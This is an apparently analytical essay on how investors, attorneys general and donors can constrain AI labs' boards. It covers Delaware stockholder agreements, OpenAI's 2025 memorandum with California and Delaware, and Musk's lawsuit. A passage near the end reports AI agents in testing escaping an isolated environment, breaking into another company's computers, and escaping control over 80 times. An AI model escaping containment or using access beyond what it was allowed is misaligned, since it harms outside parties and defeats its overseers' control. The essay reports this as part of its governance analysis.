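Supporters of the amendment wanted certainty, because stockholder agreements had become common and the *Moelis* ruling left many companies unsure whether their own were valid. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, described the aim as removing "the taint of facial invalidity". The firm has an interest in the question, since it represented Goosehead, an insurance company, against a challenge to a similar agreement. Supporters also appeal to freedom of contract, arguing that sophisticated investors can read an agreement before they buy and pay less for the shares if they dislike it.

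Laster's own article, *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*, criticises how broad the wording is. A corporation may promise that its stockholders will do something, and the text does not require those stockholders to have signed the contract. The official commentary partly answers this objection, because only the company is liable if they refuse. But the company would then be paying for the conduct of people who had not agreed to anything.

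The permanence of a contract is a more serious problem for AI developers. Stockholders and directors can amend a charter if enough of them agree, but a contract normally changes only with the other party's consent. A board that needs money urgently can therefore bind its successors to a veto they cannot remove on their own. Developers often raise very large sums, so their directors are likely to face requests for such vetoes.

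Stockholders who gain this power do not necessarily become liable for how they use it. Delaware has special rules for close corporations, which have few owners and no public market for their shares. Under FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 350*, stockholders in such a company who restrict the directors' discretion by agreement take on the directors' liability for the decisions they control. Section 122(18) has no equivalent provision. An investor with a veto could keep an unfit chief executive in office and, unless it controlled the company, would generally not be liable to the other stockholders for doing so.

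Supporters have the stronger argument about certainty, since companies had relied on these agreements for years. But the objections about permanence and responsibility are also strong. They apply mainly to consent rights, because an investor that can only give advice cannot keep anyone in office.

### Why consultation was easier to defend

Even under the Court of Chancery's February 2024 reading of the law, a board could probably have promised to consult an investor. The *Abercrombie* test concerns contracts that take away directors' judgement, and directors who must listen to an investor can still decide against the investor's wishes. Laster wrote in the *Moelis* opinion that directors are free to follow a chief executive's advice, which is different from a contract that stops them acting. He also cited *Emerald Partners v. Berlin* (2001), in which a board had asked a financial adviser to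 recommend merger terms. The court rejected the claim that the directors had abdicated, because they had kept the decision.

A duty to consult could still have been invalid if it delayed the board for too long. In *Quickturn* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a term that prevented newly elected directors from removing a takeover defence for six months. The term was temporary and covered only one subject, but it stopped the directors from acting when they might have needed to. A clause that made a board wait months for an investor's opinion would be open to the same objection, though one that required only a telephone call and a day's delay would be much safer.

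Goosehead's settlement with a stockholder shows how a company can replace a veto with consultation. Under a 2018 agreement, the company needed approval from its founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, and a few other early owners for mergers, large share issues and other major steps. It also needed their approval to hire or dismiss the chief executive and four other senior officers. In September 2022 the company made the couple's thirty-year-old son chief financial officer, and its shares fell by more than 21% in a day. The stockholder then challenged the agreement.

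Laster approved the settlement in June 2026. The early owners gave up their veto over hiring and dismissing senior officers but kept one over those officers' pay. On matters that still need the owners' approval, the board can now act without it if the directors reasonably determine that their fiduciary duties require them to. The directors must first give the owners reasonable notice and a chance to be heard at a board meeting, unless their duties require them to skip that step too. Laster noted that the owners could still sue over whether the notice and the hearing had been reasonable.

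For most decisions on the list, the owners lost their veto and got a right to be heard only when the board wants to override them. They also lost their veto over the dismissal of a chief executive, but got no right to be heard on it.

### What an investor can recover

An investor whose right to be consulted is threatened would do best to seek an injunction, a court order that makes the company consult before it acts. But if the board breaks the clause by keeping its deliberations secret, the investor may not learn of the plan in time to go to court. A judge could later order the directors to hear the investor, but they could then simply confirm their decision. Courts are also reluctant to force a company to keep working with an executive it no longer trusts.

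Damages are difficult to recover because the investor must prove that the breach caused its loss. Suppose the investor's stake loses $1 billion in value after the board dismisses the chief executive without first calling the investor as promised. To recover that sum, the investor would have to show what it would have advised, that the directors would have followed the advice, and that the stake would then have kept its value. The directors can answer that they would have listened and gone ahead anyway, which the contract allowed.

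The investor has a better chance of recovering costs that an early call would have avoided even if the board had made the same decision, such as the cost of an emergency plan to reassure customers. Those sums are likely to be much smaller.

A consent right is easier to value than a right to be heard, because investors buy and sell voting power. When Laster assessed the legal fees in the *Moelis* case, he drew on studies of what investors pay for votes, which suggested that control was worth between 1% and 5% of the company's market value, or about $36 million to $178 million. He was measuring the benefit of the lawsuit, not damages for a broken contract, and the reversal of his decision also undid the $6 million fee he had awarded.

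The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance what the company will pay if it fails to consult. Under ordinary contract law, the sum must be a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a penalty, and a loss that may be zero is hard to estimate. In the same 2024 act, the Delaware General Assembly let companies that agree to merge set penalties for a failed deal regardless of that rule, but it made no such exception for stockholder agreements.

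For a strategic partner, a right to terminate may be worth more than any claim for money, because the partner can stop supplying computing power or refuse the next round of funding without proving a loss. But if the consequences are too severe, the clause may restrict the board almost as much as a veto. In *Grimes v. Donald*, Delaware's courts accepted an employment contract under which a chief executive could collect up to $20 million if he decided that the board had interfered unreasonably. In a 2023 case about Masimo, a medical technology company, the Court of Chancery let a challenge proceed where changing a third of the board could have triggered a payment of up to $1 billion. A laboratory that could lose all its computing power because of a missed telephone call would be closer to Masimo's position.

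### One clause in four settings

Suppose an investor's contract says, "The company shall not remove its chief executive without prior good-faith consultation with the investor." "Prior" could mean before the vote or before the public announcement, but the investor can influence the decision only if the directors consult it before they vote. "Good faith" probably means that the directors must still be open to persuasion and must explain enough for the investor to respond usefully, much as the Gunning criteria require. Mira Murati's call to Microsoft on 17 November 2023 would have come too late to satisfy this clause. A call from an independent director two days earlier, giving reasons, probably would have satisfied it.

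Before August 2024, the clause would have been part of an ordinary corporation's governance if it appeared in a stockholder agreement, but its status in a contract to supply computing power would have been less clear. In *Wagner v. BRP Group* (2024), the Court of Chancery said that a founder's approval right over large transactions was invalid in a governance agreement but "could well be valid in a commercial agreement". The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2026, again because of delay. The duty to consult would probably have survived in either kind of contract, since the directors kept the decision. A consent right over the same dismissal would have been in serious doubt in a stockholder agreement and would have had a better chance in a supply contract.

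Since August 2024, the corporation has been able to give a stockholder either right by contract. If its directors dismiss the chief executive without consulting the investor, the company has broken the contract, but the dismissal probably stands, because the investor's remedy is against the company. The same provision in the charter would be stronger, because it would limit the board's own authority and a court could set the dismissal aside. In either document, a careful drafter would add an exception like Goosehead's for cases in which the directors reasonably believe their duties forbid them to consult.

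OpenAI's former business subsidiary was a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC), and section 141(a) does not govern either. Delaware generally lets the owners of such entities arrange management as they like and reduce or remove the managers' fiduciary duties. The subsidiary could therefore have promised Microsoft consultation or a veto with little legal risk, and Microsoft did hold a veto over "Major Decisions". But it was the charity's board that dismissed Sam Altman. To secure a say in that decision, Microsoft would have needed a promise from the charity itself, because a clause in the subsidiary's agreement would not have bound the charity without its consent.

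A promise from the charity would have been the hardest to secure. Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders, and a charity has none. The official commentary confirms that a corporation can make similar contracts with other parties under its general power to contract, but that power does not override section 141(a), so the older cases would still apply. The closest is *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), in which the trustees of a Delaware foundation had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them. The court refused to treat the agreement as binding because the trustees, unlike stockholders, had only duties and no rights of their own to bargain with.

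On that reasoning, a charity's directors probably could not give an investor a veto over their choice of chief executive, except perhaps in a genuine commercial contract. A promise to consult the investor would be safer, because the directors would still make the decision. But their first duty would be to the charity's purpose. If OpenAI's directors had been bound by such a promise in 2023, they could have argued that the risk of a leak to Altman obliged them to break it, and Microsoft would have had to prove what it had lost by not being consulted.

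## The attorneys general and OpenAI's recapitalisation, 2024 to 2026

In October 2025, Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, obtained about 20 binding promises from OpenAI's charity, which an investor would have struggled to do. Although neither owned shares in OpenAI or supplied it with computing power, they had leverage because OpenAI wanted to recapitalise and either of them could have gone to court to try to stop it. The recapitalisation also needed Microsoft's agreement.

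### Why a charity answers to a state official

A charity has no stockholders to hold its board to account, so the attorney general acts for the people the charity exists to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. It also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. An attorney general steps in when directors neglect a charity's purpose or let its assets go to someone else, but does not run the charity or choose its directors.

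OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so Bonta's authority over it was open to argument. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs how a corporation's directors must behave. The petitioners who wrote to Bonta in April 2025 argued that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had little contact with Delaware. Their petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, relied on the 2012 California appeal decision *Lidow v. Superior Court*. OpenAI (2025) answered the following month that it was obeying the law, but it did not address the arguments about Bonta's authority. By October it had signed an agreement that describes the charity as subject to the California statute, so Bonta did not have to litigate the question.

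### The plan OpenAI gave up

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to turn its charity into a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run and control the business, while the charity would hire its own staff and pay for work in health care, education and science. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that Bonta then asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity.

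The plan would have weakened the attorneys general as well as the charity. They supervise charities, so they could oversee OpenAI's business only while a charity controlled it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that if the new company had grossly disregarded the mission, only its stockholders could have acted. The charity would have received a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the business, depending on the valuation used.

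In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the charity would stay in control. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reported that it did so after discussions with both offices and nonprofit groups. Jennings's office credits its own "engagement and prompting", along with Bonta's. OpenAI was also facing Elon Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign, so nobody can measure exactly how much the offices contributed. Unlike the campaigners, though, the offices had the power to complicate the plan or perhaps halt it, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) noted.

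The two offices spent the next five months on the revised plan. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Delaware's Supreme Court was then considering a case about that bank's agreement with its founder. In September, after the deaths of two ChatGPT users, one of whom had killed another person, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that obligation. Later that month, Bonta told Bloomberg News (2025) that he was "encouraged" by a meeting with Sam Altman and other executives.

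Bonta's office and the charity signed their agreement on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and the recapitalisation closed. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the previous structure, in which the charity managed the business and had a right to all profit above the investors' caps. Other critics told CalMatters that the charity was only nominally in control.

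### What OpenAI promised

The full terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MoU, a contract between Bonta and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, so if the company broke one of the terms, California would have to enforce it through the Foundation. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation, which suggests it had few staff of its own.

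Delaware's statement contains nearly the same commitments but leaves out California's terms on keeping both headquarters in the state and on charitable assets held there. The table classifies the MoU's main duties on the scale from notice to consent.

| MoU clause | Duty | Who benefits from it | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | Foundation | Power to appoint and remove |
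| 7 | OpenAI Group needs written approval for six kinds of structural change | Foundation | Consent |
| 9 and 11 | The Safety and Security Committee approves safety and security actions and can halt a release | Foundation's committee | Consent |
| 10 | The committee's chair attends all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and sees the papers | Foundation's committee | Observer |
| 13 | OpenAI Group supplies staff, research and services free of charge; the Foundation's view prevails in a dispute | Foundation | Power to decide |
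| 9 | OpenAI promptly supplies the contract that sets out the committee's approval right | Attorney general | Notice, afterwards |
| 11 | The Foundation reports material changes to the committee's authority in advance | Attorney general | Notice, no set period |
| 18 | Senior managers are available to meet every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | Attorney general | Notice, with a chance to ask questions |
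| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning of four kinds of decision | Attorney general | Notice, beforehand |
| 17 | OpenAI Group reports on its mission at least once a year | Public | Notice, afterwards |

The Foundation holds every consent right, and the attorney general has only rights to information. Nobody has a right to consultation in the strict sense, because no clause requires OpenAI to ask for an outsider's view and consider it before deciding.

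#### Directors

Clause 2 gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but does not use that word for removing them. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes at the time of the recapitalisation would have required about nine-tenths of the other shares, and so the support of Microsoft, which then held 27% of the company. Investors therefore have a weak power to remove directors who put the mission ahead of profit, and the Foundation can choose the replacements.

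The Foundation's rights last as long as it keeps its special Class N shares. Under clause 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or most of its assets, or create other shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, and the MoU does not let the attorney general forbid it.

#### Safety decisions

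On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. This rule is hard to apply because the MoU says only that such issues include the Safety and Security Committee's decisions, and does not otherwise define them. Many decisions are both commercial and related to safety, such as when to launch a model or how much computing power to use for monitoring it. If the board treated a launch date as purely commercial, it could consider profit when setting it. Not For Private Gain also criticises the rule for not covering lobbying, where the company's interests may conflict with the mission.

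The committee's strongest power is to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its wider approval right rests on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group and on a resolution that the charity's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, so the public could not tell which actions needed the committee's approval.

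The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. OpenAI has given it a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models sooner. The same objection applies to the Foundation's 26% stake, which funds its charitable work, because delaying a model may cost the Foundation billions of dollars even when the delay serves the mission.

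### Twenty-one days

The Foundation must notify California's attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware's statement covers the first three of these.

This notice meets part of the Gunning test for real consultation. It comes before the Foundation consents, although by then the parties may have negotiated the whole transaction. It must include all material facts, and the 21 days do not begin until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. But 21 days is short, given that Jennings spent more than a year on the recapitalisation, and the Foundation does not have to consider the attorney general's opinion. The notice mainly gives the attorney general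 time to go to court before the transaction closes.

A change of chief executive is not one of the four triggers. Jennings's summary refers more loosely to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but replacing one executive would not obviously count. If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman again, they would not have to warn the two attorneys general first, just as they did not have to warn Microsoft in 2023.

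Dismissing the chief executive would probably be harder now. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce news site's summary of an analysis by Musk's expert witness, David Schizer, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors must agree to the removal. In 2023 a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. If that account is right, a majority of the Foundation's directors could still force the chief executive out by replacing OpenAI Group directors who refused, but it would be slower and much harder to keep secret.

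The MoU also does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents to the attorney general, which turned out to be its most important omission. It provides for "timely information" about OpenAI's operations before the regular meetings, but an incident just after one meeting could go unreported for months until the next.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments in September 2026. It found five met and three possibly broken. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, because outsiders could not check them. For example, there is no public information about how often the meetings with the attorneys general took place or what anyone said at them.

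#### Two boards with nearly the same members

The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Zico Kolter, did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, to its own board only.

The appointment came roughly six weeks before the deadline, during a public outcry over OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the agreement published around its first anniversary, concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls this the bare minimum. The MoU's wording leaves some doubt, since clause 14 requires "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit) to serve only on the Foundation's board. That could mean someone already on the Foundation's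 board in October 2025 should have left OpenAI Group's board. Delaware's version requires only that two Foundation directors stay off OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy it.

After Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. This overlap matters most for the consent rights in clause 7. If OpenAI Group's board wants to sell the company, it needs the consent of the Foundation's board, where the same nine people are a majority. They owe different duties in the two roles, and the MoU requires them to attend annual training on the difference. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

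One argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on OpenAI Group's board know what the company is doing. The charity's directors lacked that knowledge before 2023, and separate boards might recreate the problem. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer on the Group's board, without being one of its directors, and the Foundation could seek this arrangement for more of its own directors.

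#### Directors' outside interests

OpenAI Group's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who is independent. Altman is the only employee on it, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement on a narrow definition of independence. But Not For Private Gain rated the clause as possibly broken, because most of the directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

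The *OpenAI Report Card* lists further ties. About two months after the MoU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion.

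ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to Bonta that the Cerebras holdings were "evidence of self-dealing". The letter cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which requires a charity to follow special procedures when a director has a material interest in one of its transactions. That section was written for charities incorporated in California, so it probably does not apply to a purchase by a Delaware charity's business arm. A conflict of interest is not improper if the directors disclose it and step aside, and Altman testified that he had done so where appropriate. His testimony does not show whether the other directors did the same over Cerebras. The MoU requires a conflict of interest policy, but OpenAI had not published details of one by September 2026.

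#### The Safety and Security Committee

Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally requested delays is the best evidence that the new arrangements work. He added that the committee had delayed other models simply by asking for more data before its final review.

The committee consists of part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that it had its own staff. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, which limits how much can be read into his description, but it omits the Foundation's most important job under the MoU.

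Clause 13 of the MoU obliges OpenAI Group to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement. The Foundation's directors therefore have the authority to hire a safety staff at the company's expense. But the clause sets no minimum, so OpenAI Group can comply by providing little if that is all the directors request. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the MoU's requirements by treating it as obliging the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

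The critics also accuse OpenAI of removing the word "safety" from its mission statement. Not For Private Gain, which also opposed the restructuring, rated the mission clause as met because the MoU protects the mission as stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and the group found no public change to that since the recapitalisation. The charge that OpenAI has dissolved four teams working on safety over about two years is more serious in practice, although the MoU does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

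In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and let the tests continue. Decisions about how to respond concerned safety and security, so under the MoU OpenAI should have considered only the mission in making them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier suspicious activity.

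Halting a release, the power people usually attribute to the committee, would not have helped in this incident, because the harm came from testing models that OpenAI had not released. The committee's mandate also covers model development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on testing. To do that, it would have had to know what was happening inside OpenAI's research systems, and part-time directors would depend on managers to tell them.

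OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. The company also slowed some of its training, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, and in September announced a procedure for disclosing similar incidents. These steps are substantial, though most came after an outside company had reported the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. It was the first suit by a state over the agents' conduct, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

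The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. The complaint describes the July incident as foreseeable and attributes it to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company.

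According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has publicly called these "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that they are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

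Bonta's lawyers also allege that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the attorney general could not get the kind of information that the regular meetings were supposed to provide, even with subpoenas. Such conduct might also breach clause 18, although the clause ties its promise of timely information to the meetings.

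#### Why the case does not depend on the MoU

California makes two claims, neither for breach of the MoU. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Both laws apply to businesses that have never been connected with a charity, so Bonta could bring similar claims against Anthropic or Meta, whose AI systems have also gained access they should not have had.

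These claims have practical advantages for the state. Bonta can prove that a statement was misleading by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. To prove that OpenAI Group's directors broke the rule on safety decisions, he would need evidence of what they considered and would have to persuade a judge that profit had influenced them. The Unfair Competition Law also provides penalties, while the MoU has none and only sends disputes to the same San Francisco court.

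The drawback is that the case may never examine whether the charity's directors and safety committee did their job, which is the question that concerns the charity most. A judge could order safer testing without deciding whether the Foundation had supervised the company. Bonta keeps the option of a separate claim, because the MoU reserves all the attorney general's rights.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person misled as a separate violation. The Foundation would bear part of any large payment, directly or through a fall in the value of its shares, so Bonta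 is in effect asking for money from the charity whose assets he protects. An order to change the company's testing would avoid that problem and probably matter more than a payment.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first point is a fair comment on the industry but a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The second directly contradicts the complaint, and the subpoena records should show who is right. No court had ruled on the allegations when news of the filing appeared in mid-November.

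### The attorney general as overseer

The strongest evidence for oversight by attorneys general is the difference between OpenAI's plan of December 2024 and the final arrangement. The charity kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept its veto. Microsoft, with far more money at stake, had bargained mainly over its own shares and rights. The attorneys general were the only parties in the negotiations whose legal duty was to the charity's beneficiaries.

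Either attorney general could sue Foundation directors for breach of duty if they kept in office an OpenAI Group director who was undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bonta also made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information. In May 2026, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) urged him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial. The MoU would give him grounds to do so if OpenAI had withheld material facts, but a court would be reluctant to unwind a recapitalisation that investors had since relied on.

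The main weakness is timing, because both offices had their greatest leverage before the recapitalisation closed, when OpenAI needed their cooperation and had investors waiting. Now they have to prove a breach in court. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, but clause 19, as worded, requires notice of such a sale only if it changes control of OpenAI Group or weakens the Class N shares.

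Limited resources also constrain the attorney general's oversight. The Foundation pays for outside experts only when they review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice. For everyday safety oversight, the attorney general must rely on the office's own staff and budget. Eight of Bonta's lawyers signed the complaint, and they are dealing with a company that has thousands of employees and is the main source of information about its own failures.

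Bonta and Jennings are also elected politicians, and their voters are a small part of humanity. California has a particular interest in OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, about half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The MoU reflects that interest. It opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, which has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity.

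Elections can also push an attorney general towards suing, because a case against an unpopular company attracts attention. Bonta promoted the lawsuit in his newsletter six days after filing it, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Still, the lawsuit is evidence against the suspicion that California would protect OpenAI for the sake of the state budget.

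In negotiating the MoU, OpenAI accepted terms it might have resisted in court, but in exchange the terms are often vague, and important details are in documents the public cannot read. The campaigners who pressed for the MoU are not parties to it, and Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether private people can enforce a charity's purpose in some other way. The MoU has no expiry date, but a future attorney general and the Foundation could end it by written consent, and it does not require them to tell the public first.

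## Musk v. OpenAI: who may sue over a charity's purpose

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million over the next five years. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court in California, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. Most donors could not have brought such a case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's case go to trial, but on 18 May 2026 he lost because he had sued too late.

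### Why donors usually cannot sue

Donors no longer own the money they have given to a charity, and American law has traditionally left the attorney general to enforce the charity's purpose. The second Restatement of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of the law, allowed lawsuits by public officials, fellow trustees and people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust. It expressly excluded the settlor, the person whose gift created the trust. One reason for such limits is that a charity with thousands of donors could otherwise spend much of its money defending against their lawsuits.

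Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code similarly lets a charity's officers and directors sue over a breach of a charitable trust, along with the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises, and people with certain legal interests in the assets. Musk could have sued as a director until he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. After that he needed a legal interest in the assets.

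In her January 2026 ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers explained that California's courts had gradually relaxed the rule against donors suing. In *Holt* (1964), some trustees of a college of osteopathy sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The state's Supreme Court let them sue, partly because an attorney general cannot in practice enforce every charitable trust alone. In *L.B. Research* (2005), an appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship that the university had not filled with a qualified person. The third Restatement added settlors to the list of people who may sue. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing as a settlor and as someone with a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts.

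OpenAI objected that Musk had not given it the money himself. Much of it came through donor-advised funds, accounts run by firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership, and can only recommend which charities receive the money. The judge answered that Musk had recommended the gifts to OpenAI and the funds had made them. She added that many charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce if donors lost their standing to sue by using an intermediary.

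OpenAI also argued that section 5142 did not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because of OpenAI's ties to California. She relied on *Lidow*, the case petitioners had cited to the state's attorney general in April 2025.

Her ruling helps large donors who can point to conditions on their gifts. It does little for donors who attached no conditions, or for OpenAI's users or former employees. It also does not bind California's courts, which have final authority over the state's trust law.

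### Whether the gifts created a trust

Musk also had to prove that a charitable trust existed. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge expected the entire case to depend on this. Under the third Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital for medical research does. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would make its technology open source and remain a nonprofit.

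Musk relied partly on messages from the time of OpenAI's founding. When Sam Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, he replied that they had to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

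In September 2017 Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman gave a similar assurance. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

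Brockman's notes are better evidence of what he intended in 2017 than of what Musk's gifts required. Musk had given most of the money by then, and Brockman's doubts do not show that the earlier gifts had conditions. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued there were no conditions. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption had not mentioned any agreement with Musk, and Musk had later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

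The judge never settled the question. In March 2025 she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's conditions must go beyond what the charity already does, so a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit could be enough.

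If a few emails can create such a condition, a donor who gave $38 million could stop a charity from adopting a structure through which it later raised billions. An attorney general does not need to prove that any donor set conditions, because OpenAI's charity must use its assets for the purpose in its certificate of incorporation.

### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported. Three claims remained:

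- Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk said they had abandoned the purpose of his gifts, above all by moving the charity's technology and staff into a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's own witness had confirmed in a deposition that the charity transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property.
- Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.
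- Aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the restructuring, and make the defendants give up their gains. The Decoder put the sum at $134 billion, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) at $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, at up to $180 billion.

The money was to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to Musk, OPB reported. This made removing Altman more important to Musk's case, because the money would otherwise have gone to a charity that still had Altman, whom Musk accused of betraying it, on its board. Ten days before the trial, however, the judge doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted, according to *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026).

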